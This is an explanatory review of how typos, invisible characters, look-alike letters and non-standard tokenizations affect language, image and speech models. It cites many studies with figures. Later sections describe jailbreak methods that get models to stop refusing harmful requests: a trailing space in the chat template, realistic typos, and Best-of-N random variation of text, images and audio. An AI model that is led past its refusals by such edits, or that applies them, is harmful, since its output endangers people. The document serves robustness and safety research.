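Before the experiment, Lacalamita decided that a change of less than 0.1 points would hardly matter to a user. All four of these changes are larger. The grammatical variants changed the rating by at most 0.03 points, no more than the usual variation between runs, but they had a clearer effect on the popularity of Llama's choices.

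GPT-4o-mini was steadier than the two smaller models and returned a valid list for every request. The same two edits made its choices more popular, measured by IMDb votes, but only by about 2.5 times the run-to-run variation, compared with 30 and 19 times for Llama 3.2. Misspellings also caused Llama 3.2 to return no valid list for 71 of 1,200 requests, although it returned a valid list for all 200 clean requests. DeepSeek LLM 7B already failed on 13% of the clean requests.

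When requests for film recommendations were misspelled, the models suggested better-rated and better-known films, which Lacalamita describes as more generic. A plausible explanation is that the model misses some of the specific preferences in a misspelled request and defaults to famous films. A user would probably not notice, because the list still looks reasonable. In a second experiment, the same models judged descriptions of someone sharing personal information, and rated the sharing as less appropriate when the descriptions were misspelled. Neither result is strictly an error, because there is no right answer in either task. Both show that a model can respond differently to people who spell differently, even when its replies are sensible.

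### Why the verdicts differ

In these studies, DeepSeek-Reasoner reads scrambled text almost perfectly, some models lose most of their performance when text is written in decorative letters, and GPT-4o-mini recommends slightly more popular films after a typo. These findings can all be true because the studies differ in the amount of noise, the type of edit, the measure and the models.

The easiest difference between studies to overlook is the amount of noise they add. In 2024, Gan and colleagues collected the typos from their search into a benchmark, R2ATA, so that others could test larger models with them. A single chosen typo lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. By comparison, the mildest typo setting used by Zhuo and colleagues would make 20 edits in the problem about the robe. With four errors in each affected word, "typos in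 30% of words" is far worse than most people's typing, although the phrase suggests an ordinary sloppy message.

The two studies also differ in how the typos were chosen. Mistral-7B lost more than half of its accuracy to eight typos chosen to cause errors, while DeepSeek-Reasoner lost about a fifth to a larger number of random ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the newer model, is almost certainly more robust, since it solved 90% of the problems with every eligible word scrambled. But Zhuo and colleagues didn't test it with typos chosen to cause errors.

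Both studies edited the content of a task and left the instruction clean. *PromptRobust* (2023) edited the instruction and left the content alone. A damaged instruction can spoil the answer to every problem that follows it, rather than just one. The film requests mixed the two, because the user's message was both the task and the material, but the instruction about the format stayed clean. None of these results shows what would happen if every part of a prompt were noisy.

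Reported drops in accuracy are also hard to compare. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, one author may report a drop of 45 points and another a drop of 50%. A model that starts at 59%, like Qwen3-0.6B, also has fewer points to lose than one that starts at 95%. Reporting the scores before and after the edit, as Zhuo and colleagues do for every model, avoids both problems.

None of these figures come from a named model released in 2026. The newest models that Zhuo and colleagues tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025, and those in the film study are older and much smaller. The gains from size and reasoning suggest that the strongest models of 2026 would do better on the same tests, at least with random typos and shuffled letters. This is less certain for invisible characters, because Llama-3.1-70B scored 10.0% despite its size.

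### Spam filters

People often encounter language models as classifiers that filter their messages. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested three text-message filtering apps and seven open models. The researchers sent the messages to real phones from a newly registered SIM card, so that no app could recognise the sender, and checked by hand whether each app had flagged them.

The edited messages came from a set of 300 spam texts. For the visible edits, the researchers changed at most one character in each common spam word and left web addresses and phone numbers intact. For the invisible characters and look-alikes, they adapted code from Boucher and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of spam messages that each system caught.

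| System | No edits | Space inside spam words | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6 | 47.3 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| SMS Shield (iOS app) | 78.5 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 45.2 |
| VeroSMS (iOS app) | 79.3 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| satish860_sms (open model) | 96.4 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 88.3 |
| ngadou_bert (open model) | 94.1 | 62.0 | 67.9 | 90.6 |
| mrm8488_bert (open model) | 78.3 | 81.1 | 70.9 | 55.6 |

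All three apps missed more than half of the messages that contained look-alike or invisible characters. Both kinds of edit remain in a message after delivery, so a spammer could use them against these apps. The researchers reported the problem to the developers six months before publication and received no reply.

Invisible characters affected the open models to different degrees. Two of those in the table still caught about nine in ten spam messages, perhaps because their tokenizers discard such characters. A third, maria_roberta, caught only 17.6%. The paper gives this model's score without edits as 99.7%, but that figure may come from the wrong column, because in a larger test the model had caught only 68.2% of spam and correctly let through 99.7% of harmless messages. By either figure, invisible characters prevented the model from catching most of the spam.

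Among the visible edits, inserting a space inside a word did the most damage to all three apps and to five of the seven open models. Software treats "fr ee" as two different words, though a reader would see only a trivial mistake. The inserted space did more harm than replacing words with near-synonyms, after which the apps still caught about 70% of the messages. Adding or removing spaces also had the largest effect on the film ratings from Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek LLM 7B.

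Edits can also make spam easier to detect. The open model mrm8488_bert caught more spam after every visible edit than before, up to 89.0% when the researchers inserted letters. Odd spelling is common in spam, so a filter may learn to use it as a sign of spam.

Better training data solved only part of the problem. The researchers trained their own version of BERT on a large and more recent collection of messages. It caught 99.0% of unedited spam, 94.1% with a space inside the spam words, and 96.9% with an inserted letter. With look-alike letters, it caught only 41.3%, hardly more than the apps did.

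These are all fairly small classifiers, and the results don't show how a large chat model would judge the same messages. However, spammers do use this kind of edit. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* describes a campaign that split the word "funding" with invisible characters and sent its emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its filters had given edited and clean messages the same verdicts, and that it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious in itself. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the differences between the open models.

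### Refusals after ordinary typos

Chat models also perform a kind of classification when they decide whether to refuse a harmful request. Ordinary users can't make the template edits that Lin and colleagues tested, but anyone can mistype a request. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) examines this more common case by sending several open models harmful requests altered with realistic typos and paraphrases.

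After the edit, the models gave unsafe answers to some requests they had previously refused, and refused some they had previously answered unsafely. Zinjad and colleagues conclude that these models' safety training is fragile and depends on context.

Typos can change a model's responses to individual requests without changing its overall refusal rate much, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. If typos turn six refusals into unsafe answers and five unsafe answers into refusals, the refusal rate falls only from 80% to 79%, although the outcome has changed for 11 requests. Reporting only the two rates would make it seem that typos hardly matter. Counting the changes in each direction separately shows how often typos change the outcome.

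A typo that changes a model's response to a harmful request does damage only if the new response is unsafe. Zinjad and colleagues combined typos with paraphrases, so their overall finding doesn't isolate the effect of typos. It does show that a model can respond differently to a neatly written request in a safety test than to the same request from someone who types carelessly.

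## Why a small edit can change the answer

A person who reads past a typo can use the shapes of the letters, but a language model has only the tokens. The usual explanation of why small edits matter starts from this difference. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The edit changes the tokens.
2. The new tokens are rare, or the model learned them in other contexts.
3. The model's output depends on the contexts in which it learned its tokens.
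4. Therefore the output changes.

Nearly every edit changes the tokens, but that alone doesn't determine how much the answer will change. The change in tokens may explain only a small part of the damage, because large chat models can read ordinary text split into very unusual tokens with little loss of accuracy.

### How much one edit changes the tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared character replacement with word deletion across five tokenizer families. At a noise level of 10%, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Deleting a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas replacing a character breaks up the tokens of a word that stays in the text.

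Tao and colleagues report that character noise disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion. They compared equal percentages of characters and words, but changing 10% of a text's characters takes several times as many edits as deleting 10% of its words. For a single edit, the ratio is closer to two or three.

The effect depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of "doctro", a misspelling of "doctor" that one tokenizer splits into "doc" and "tro". Tokenizers that store whole words tended to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that use smaller pieces, because an edit to a word stored whole changes its tokens more. An edit leaves the tokens unchanged only if software removes it first, as when a tokenizer discards an invisible character.

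Tao and colleagues tested whether tokenization contributes to the damage by giving four models the same further training and having them rate how similar two sentences are. Three of the models read tokens, while the fourth, CANINE, reads one character at a time, so a typo can't break its input into smaller pieces. With 10% of the characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its original score, and the others kept 49 to 55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept 85 to 90% of their original scores.

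Reading single characters therefore helped specifically against character edits, as expected. But CANINE, which has no tokens to break, still lost 30% of its score, so something else must cause much of the damage.

The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of lost meaning. When word edits and character edits changed the same number of tokens, the word edits shifted a model's internal representation of the sentence about three times as far. A misspelled "wonderful" keeps most of the letters that identify the word, while deleting it removes them all.

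### A space that usually precedes a number

Even a token that occurs often in training can change the answer if it appears in an unusual place. Lin and colleagues discovered this through an error in another experiment with Vicuna-7B. They then tested several open models with a single space token added to the end of the template. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model failed to refuse.

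| Model | Original template | With a space at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 72 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how tokenizers handle spaces. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a separate space token is rare and appears only in particular contexts. The researchers tokenized 10,000 samples of web text with each model's tokenizer and recorded what followed these separate spaces. For every tokenizer, it was most often a number.

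If the models had learned this pattern, a space at the end of the template should make them begin their replies with a number, as in a numbered list. Most models tended to do this with the space, and none did without it. A reply that opens with "1." is already past the point where a refusal would normally start, and the model then continues the list.

A training experiment provides the best evidence for this account. Lin and colleagues further trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space token before each sample for one copy. When tested with the added space, the copy trained without it failed to refuse harmful requests 99% of the time, compared with 23% for the copy trained with it. Training the model on the same token in a new context removed most of the effect, although punctuation marks could still cause failures.

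Llama 2 appears to have learned something similar during its fine-tuning. It begins every reply with a space, so a space in that position is not unusual. Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokenizer and so receive the same extra token, yet their failure rates were 100% and Llama 2's was 0%. The result therefore depends on what each model learned to do after the token, not on the token alone.

A large change in the model's predictions doesn't always produce a harmful answer. The space changed the most likely next tokens almost as much for MPT as for Vicuna, but MPT's failures rose by only six. The space also did little harm to Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics, which suggests that it mainly affects how a reply begins rather than how well the model understands the request.

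The experiment requires access to the chat template, and Lin and colleagues present it as a way to study models rather than as a practical attack. The results show that a single token can have this effect, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current chat models may not share the weakness.

### Incomplete and undertrained tokens

A space at the end of a prompt is one case of the partial token problem, in which a prompt stops partway through what would normally be one token. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for prompts that end in the middle of a word. If a vocabulary contains "World" as a single token, the token "Wor" is rarely followed by "ld" in the training data, because the tokenizer joins them. "Wor" appears instead before other text, such as the exclamation mark in "Wor!". If a prompt ends in "Wor", the model will therefore give "ld"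 a low probability, although most readers would add it at once.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found this failure in leading models. It points out that a model may be very unlikely to produce an unusual token sequence and still understand one that occurs earlier in the prompt. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 tried to reduce the problem by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during training, but did not publish a test of whether this helped.

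A token can also hold only part of a character. When a byte-level tokenizer splits the Cyrillic "а" into D0 and B0, neither token identifies the letter. D0 can begin any of 64 code points, from U+0400 to U+043F, and B0 can end many other characters. The model has to combine the two tokens before it can connect the letter with a Latin "a".

Undertrained tokens, also called glitch tokens, are vocabulary entries that didn't appear in the training text, so the model never learned useful vectors for them. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that these tokens give attackers more opportunities than other tokens do, and they cite a method by Land and Bartolo that finds them automatically. But many of the tokens in Lin and colleagues' own experiments were very common in training and occurred in particular contexts. An ordinary typo usually breaks a word into short pieces that do appear in training text,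 so undertrained tokens probably explain few of the failures on misspelled prompts.

### The same text in unusual tokens

A typo changes both the text and its tokens. To test the effect of the tokens alone, researchers keep the text fixed and override the tokenizer. Suppose a vocabulary contains only the single letters and "pa", "pay" and "pal". The word "paypal" then has nine tokenizations, because "pay" can be split in three ways (p, a, y; pa, y; or pay) and so can "pal". The tokenizer always produces "pay" and "pal", but a researcher with access to the model can feed it any of the other eight.

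Zhuo and colleagues did this with the unedited problems from GSM8K. In one test, every character became a separate token. In another, they cut each word at a random point and tokenized the halves separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e". Random cuts lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 94.1% to 93.5% and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 93.6% to 93.2%, differences small enough to be chance. Single characters had a larger effect, especially on small models:

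| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |

Fragmentation alone eliminated more than half of the smallest model's correct answers but lowered Qwen3-30B's score by less than three points. The models' replies contained no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to put them back together.

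Zheng and colleagues ran similar tests on 20 benchmarks. These are the shares of normal performance that three chat models kept, averaged over all the benchmarks:

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The two groups' results are similar where they overlap. On GSM8K with one token per character, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 66.0% in this study and 69.6% in the other. OLMo-2 did much worse than Qwen-2.5 at the same size, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how well a model performs with this tokenization. The model that scored highest with normal tokens also retained the most performance.

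Splitting text into unusual tokens sometimes improved the model's accuracy, even though it was trained on the standard ones. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, the 8B model's accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at describing what a piece of code does.

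All of these splits were random or followed a simple rule, so the tests measure average-case robustness. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Geh and colleagues in which deliberately chosen tokenizations of an unchanged text led models to give unsafe answers. Someone who can feed tokens directly to a model may therefore do more harm than the random tests suggest, though a person typing into a chat window can't choose the tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also keeps the text identical and varies only the tokens, and it reports that robustness is uneven across languages, so English mathematics problems may be a favourable case.

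### Unusual tokens look like misspellings

Much of chat models' tolerance seems to come from fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave requests split into single characters to base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The output was barely readable, with words such as "hoome" and "haviin", although it sometimes showed that the model had understood the request. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which had been fine-tuned on example requests and replies, answered in normal English.

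The researchers then repeated the instruction tuning on a small Llama model, removing one component at a time. They scored the output by the share of its words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The share was 79% after normal instruction tuning, 7% without the template that separates the request from the reply, and 18% with the template but ordinary text in place of real instructions. The model apparently has to learn that its reply is a separate turn and need not continue the style of the request.

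Two further tests show that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B recognises words split into unusual tokens but can't reliably tell them from misspelled words. It correctly repeated such words 90.8% of the time, and the chat version did so 92.0% of the time. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was correct but split into unusual tokens, the base version was right 48.2% of the time and the chat version 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

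So both models treat an odd token split as a typo. The base model continues in what looks like the same careless style, while the chat model has learned to write properly however the request is written. Base models do imitate the contexts in which they learned their tokens, which supports the claim that output depends on those contexts. The chat model shows that fine-tuning can largely remove this dependence, as it did for the space at the end of the template.

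### Lost letters and added noise

Fragmentation cost Qwen3-30B only 2.7 points on clean problems. The same model solved just 40.7% of the problems when every eligible word was shuffled, and 43.4% with an invisible character after every visible one. Heavy edits must therefore do harm in other ways. Three causes are easy to confuse because a single edit can involve all of them:

- **Fragmentation:** the letters are intact and in order, but the tokenizer splits them into more pieces.
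- **Lost information:** letters are missing or wrong, or their order is gone.
- **Noise:** the original letters are all there, but the model has to ignore others mixed in with them.

Some edits remove information that no tokenizer can recover. In one of the shuffled problems from Zhuo and colleagues, "takes" became "tskea". The same letters also spell "steak", "skate" and "stake", so the model needs the rest of the sentence to identify the original word. If the neighbouring words are also damaged, there may be too little context to do so.

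An experiment with visible noise shows that more fragmentation can help. Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A after every character, but it did much better when they inserted two, which doubled the noise. The single A had often merged with a neighbouring letter to form an unrelated token. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, two As no longer did better than one. If fragmentation were the main problem, splitting the text further should have made things worse.

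Invisible characters usually leave each letter in its own token. Llama-3.1-70B read single letters with 88.3% accuracy, but with only 10.0% accuracy when an invisible character followed each one. For that model, the added characters caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy, rather than the splitting of words into letters.

### How models recover the words

Zhuo and colleagues expected a model to handle noisy text as a careful person might, by finding the pattern in the noise, writing out a clean copy, and then solving the problem. To check, they had Qwen3-30B categorize its own replies to the problems with one invisible character inserted after each visible one, so the categories are approximate.

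| Reply | Share of replies | Correct answers within the group |
|---|---|---|
| contains an accurate clean copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| contains a copy with errors | 44.9% | 28% |
| contains no copy | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model copied the problem accurately, it nearly always answered correctly, but a faulty copy helped no more than writing no copy at all. Some problems may be easier both to copy and to solve, so the researchers also tried to make the model write a copy. An instruction to remove the meaningless characters raised the model's accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%.

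The worked example had an even larger effect on Llama-3.1-70B, raising its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. The model had previously written no clean copy in 95.1% of its replies. Much of its weakness therefore came from failing to clean up the text, which it could often do when shown how. With three invisible characters after every visible one, however, the worked example raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 2.6% to 8.5%.

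Writing a copy explains only part of the recovery. When half of the eligible words were shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 64.6% of the problems if told to rewrite the text first and 56.6% if told not to, so it could evidently understand most of them without a written copy. The copies it did write contained whole words. Given the letters of "the" with invisible characters between them, the model wrote "the" as one token, even when the worked example spelled out its copy letter by letter. The model has therefore already recognised the word by the time it writes it.

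This recognition must happen inside the network. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from earlier ones. The model can thus combine single letters step by step until one position represents the whole word. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that models have an implicit vocabulary and can assemble words from unfamiliar token sequences.

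Zhuo and colleagues found that some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, attended mostly to the visible characters rather than the invisible ones. They also compared the vectors for clean and noisy versions of the same text, averaged across the layers, and found that the vectors became less similar as the text grew longer. A fixed rule for skipping invisible characters would work equally well at any length, so the model seems to filter them only approximately, with errors that add up.

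The evidence from attention is weaker than it looks. It comes from tests of Qwen3-14B with three invisible characters after each visible one. Some attention heads could pick out the right characters, but the model solved only 0.3% of the problems. The researchers call these tests initial attempts and have not traced the recovery to particular parts of the network.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models can read shuffled words because of rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding each token's position. It gives neighbouring positions similar codes, so the letters of a shuffled word stay close together and the model might treat them almost as an unordered set. This is a conjecture, since they did not compare models with different position codes. Rotary embedding may make the recovery possible, but something else must determine whether a model learns to do it, because the whole Qwen3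 family uses this embedding and its accuracy on fully shuffled problems ranges from 0.8% to 71.6%.

### Models that read bytes

In several tests, models that read bytes directly have usually been harder to disrupt than models that use a tokenizer, but the difference is smaller than we would expect if tokenization caused most of the damage.

*ByT5* (2021) introduced a byte-reading model and compared it with mT5, a token-reading model with the same number of parameters. The task was to judge, in several languages, whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to five kinds of noise, first when the noise was only in the test data and then when it was also in the training data.

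| Noise | mT5, new noise | ByT5, new noise | mT5, after training on it | ByT5, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters dropped | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| spaced capitals ("A N O W L") | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| all capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5's performance fell less in every comparison. Its advantage was large for random capitals, which keep every letter but change nearly every token. The advantage was smaller for dropped letters, which remove information, and almost vanished when both models were trained on that noise. This fits the distinction between fragmentation and lost information.

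Some of ByT5's robustness may come from its additional computation rather than from its use of bytes. mT5 uses 42% of its parameters for its vocabulary, while ByT5 uses almost none for this and puts them into its layers instead. ByT5 also processes far more positions for the same sentence, and it took 6.4 to 9.5 times as long as mT5 to complete this task.

Other results from the same period are mixed. *MANTa* (2022) tested models with randomly deleted, replaced and inserted bytes. Byte and token models performed similarly when they had not been trained on noisy text. After such training, the byte models adapted well, but the token model T5 quickly got worse. In *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022), a model that builds its word vectors from bytes did better than BERT, which reads tokens, on all four kinds of noise. ByT5 did better still on dropped characters,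 but the paper warns that ByT5 was trained on a much larger set of web pages that already contained noisy text.

Training data is also the main complication in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), which compares two larger models, a byte model with 8 billion parameters and a token model with the Llama 3 design, both trained on the same data. It tests them on HellaSwag, a set of questions about which sentence best continues a text, with five kinds of character noise added.

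| Model | Training data | Clean questions | Noisy questions, average | 10% of characters dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% | 53.8% |
| Byte Latent Transformer | the same data | 80.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1, tokens | 16 trillion tokens | 80.7% | 64.3% | 57.3% |

With the same training data, noise lowered the token model's score by 22.2 points and the byte model's by 16.3, so reading bytes removed about a quarter of the drop. Llama 3.1 matched the byte model's average score on noisy questions after training on 16 times as much data. This suggests that more data can make up for the tokenizer, at least on this test, but that it takes far more.

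The extra data did not help on tasks about the letters themselves. The byte model spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the token model trained on the same data. On replacing one letter with another, the byte model scored 48.7% and Llama 3.1 scored 1.2%. A model can therefore understand misspelled text fairly well and still be poor at manipulating spelling.

Recent byte models still segment their input. Processing every byte separately is slow, so they group the bytes into patches and run most of the network on those. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small model to predict each next byte and starts a new patch where the prediction is uncertain. A typo makes the following bytes harder to predict, so it probably changes the patches, much as it changes the tokens in a token model. But the byte model can still use the individual bytes, which a token model never receives.

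Minixhofer and colleagues built Bolmo by converting an existing token model, Olmo 3 7B, into a byte model with less than 1% of the usual training. Bolmo approaches the performance of good token models and does much better than the original on questions about characters. However, it keeps part of the old vocabulary. It adds to each byte's vector the vector of the longest old token that ends at that byte, so a misspelling still changes which token vectors are added. Doing better on character questions in clean text doesn't guarantee that Bolmo will handle damaged text well.

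According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used tokens at the end of 2025. Byte models continued to improve in 2026, although converting a token model to bytes can still reduce its accuracy. The fully byte-level model in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) averaged 58.1% on seven clean benchmarks, while Bolmo's 1B version averaged 60.4%. Both were converted from the same token model, OLMo 2 1B. Comparing a converted model with its original would test the tokenization argument more fairly than comparing ByT5 with mT5 did, because the converted model inherits most of what the original learned. If both were given the same misspelled prompts, differences in training data would explain much less of the difference in their accuracy losses.

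## Whether the same explanation holds for images and speech

A photograph has no spelling, yet a change too small to see can make an image classifier fail. If broken tokens were the whole explanation for text, the resemblance would be a coincidence. A more general argument leaves tokens out:

1. Many inputs look, sound or read the same to a person.
2. Training covers only a few of them.
3. The model's output varies among the others, and some of them make it fail.
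4. Someone can try many of them.
5. Therefore that person will probably find one that fails.

The argument depends mostly on the second half of premise 3. As with retried typos, enough random tries will eventually turn up even a rare failure. If a share p of the variants fails, the chance of at least one failure in N random tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is zero, no number of tries will produce a failure, however much the model's wording varies.

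### The premises in text, images and sound

The first premise, that an input has a huge number of versions people can't tell apart, holds for text, images and speech. A 100-letter text in which every letter has one look-alike has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, versions that look the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Nobody would notice if some of them rose or fell by one brightness step out of 255, so the number of versions that look the same has more than 71,000 digits. The same calculation for a second of speech, recorded as 16,000 numbers, gives a number with more than 7,000 digits.

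The second premise is literally true, because no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of these versions. But a model can correctly handle a variant it never saw in training if its training covered that kind of variation, as it did for the copy of Vicuna-7B trained to expect an extra space. The training data of commercial models are secret, so outsiders usually infer gaps in the data from the failures that the gaps are supposed to explain.

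Text differs most from images and speech on the third premise, because it can't change gradually. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust every pixel of an image slightly, but replacing one letter may give the model tokens with very different vectors. Image edits are invisible because they are small, while an invisible text edit changes the stored characters without changing how the text looks on screen.

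Sound behaves like images in this respect. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase they chose by altering recordings so slightly that the new waveform was over 99.9% similar to the old one. They needed access to the recogniser's weights.

### Why tiny changes to an image add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the best-known explanation of adversarial images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks behave almost linearly near any given image, so that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier's score is w · x, where x lists the pixel values and w their weights. Adding a change η gives

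w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If each value can change by at most ε, the most damaging pattern moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the change is about 5.9. If the weights are of similar size, moving each value up or down by ε at random typically changes the score by only ε × m × √n, or about 0.015. The chosen pattern therefore changes the score nearly 400 times as much as random noise. In an example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a pattern of this kind turned a 57.7% prediction of "panda" into a 99.3% prediction of "gibbon".

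Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed this account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The score w · x can also grow with the number of pixels, so a large summed change may not be large relative to the score. They also showed that linear classifiers aren't always vulnerable to adversarial images. In their view, these images exist because the boundary between two classes runs close to the training images and is tilted in directions in which those images hardly vary, so the training data doesn't correct the tilt. This is a geometric version of the second premise.

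### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Images contain faint patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can then change them without a person noticing.

In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered ordinary labelled photographs so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, then relabelled each with that wrong class. To a person, the new data set was full of errors, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images still did far better than chance on normal, correctly labelled photographs. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help a classifier recognise real cats.

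Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that hidden patterns in the data can't explain all adversarial images. He constructed some that fooled a classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs. He also gave an example in which the data contain no hidden patterns, yet a classifier trained on a limited, partly mislabelled sample still has adversarial examples. Adversarial examples can therefore come from hidden patterns or from ordinary training errors.

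The linear account fits a typo poorly, because a typo is one large change to a few tokens rather than thousands of tiny changes. HotFlip's success shows only that a linear estimate can be good enough to rank letter swaps. The feature account fits text edits better. In web text, a number tends to follow a separate space token, and odd spelling is common in spam. Both are real patterns that a model can learn but most readers would never use to judge what a message means.

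### Changes that people see and models miss

A model can also fail to react to a difference that is obvious to people. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can perceive the just noticeable difference. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that take both images and text, measuring the smallest change to an image that a model can detect. Its data set has more than 21,000 reference images and 489,000 altered ones, covering simple distortions, inserted content and changes in three-dimensional position. GPT-4o and the InternVL2.5 models had trouble with basic comparisons and performed well below humans.

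In a pilot study, researchers gradually changed the contrast of 50 photographs. Over one range in which people noticed a difference, 10 of 16 open models did not change their responses. Three small models did not change their responses over any range tested. Larger models were not always more sensitive, since the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reacted far more often than the 72-billion-parameter version.

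This is the reverse of an invisible attack, and both weaknesses can exist in the same model. Changing the contrast moves all the pixels in a simple, common way, which training may have taught the model to ignore, whereas a pattern computed from the gradient moves them in the directions to which the model is most sensitive. Chen and colleagues did not choose their distortions to fool a particular model, so a model's insensitivity to them isn't evidence that it is safe against distortions chosen to fool it. Their results do show that the third premise can't be assumed for every kind of variation.

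### One test on text, images and speech

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how random variation affects refusals in text, images and speech. For each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, they submitted varied versions until the model gave a harmful reply or they reached a limit. They varied the capitals and spelling of text requests, the lettering and background of requests written in images, and the sound of recorded speech. The method needs only the model's outputs.

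The success rate here is the share of the 159 requests that received at least one harmful reply:

| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries | Speech, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no speech input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The different limits on tries hardly affect the comparison, because GPT-4o had already reached 87% with text after 7,200 tries. Given each request once, without edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to one of the 159 (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none.

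With so many tries, even rare grading errors would matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 10,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues used a model as the grader but read every reply it flagged. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. They also turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker could.

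These variations are easy to see or hear, so the experiment tests whether a model refuses consistently when a request changes form but keeps its meaning. It provides little evidence about edits that nobody would notice.

### Whether variation is the cause

Chat models pick tokens partly at random, so repeating an identical request can eventually get a harmful reply. To measure this, Hughes and colleagues repeated unedited requests 500 times. Across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied text requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 identical ones. With speech, varied requests succeeded 3 times as often on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini. Claude never gave a harmful reply to the unvaried images.

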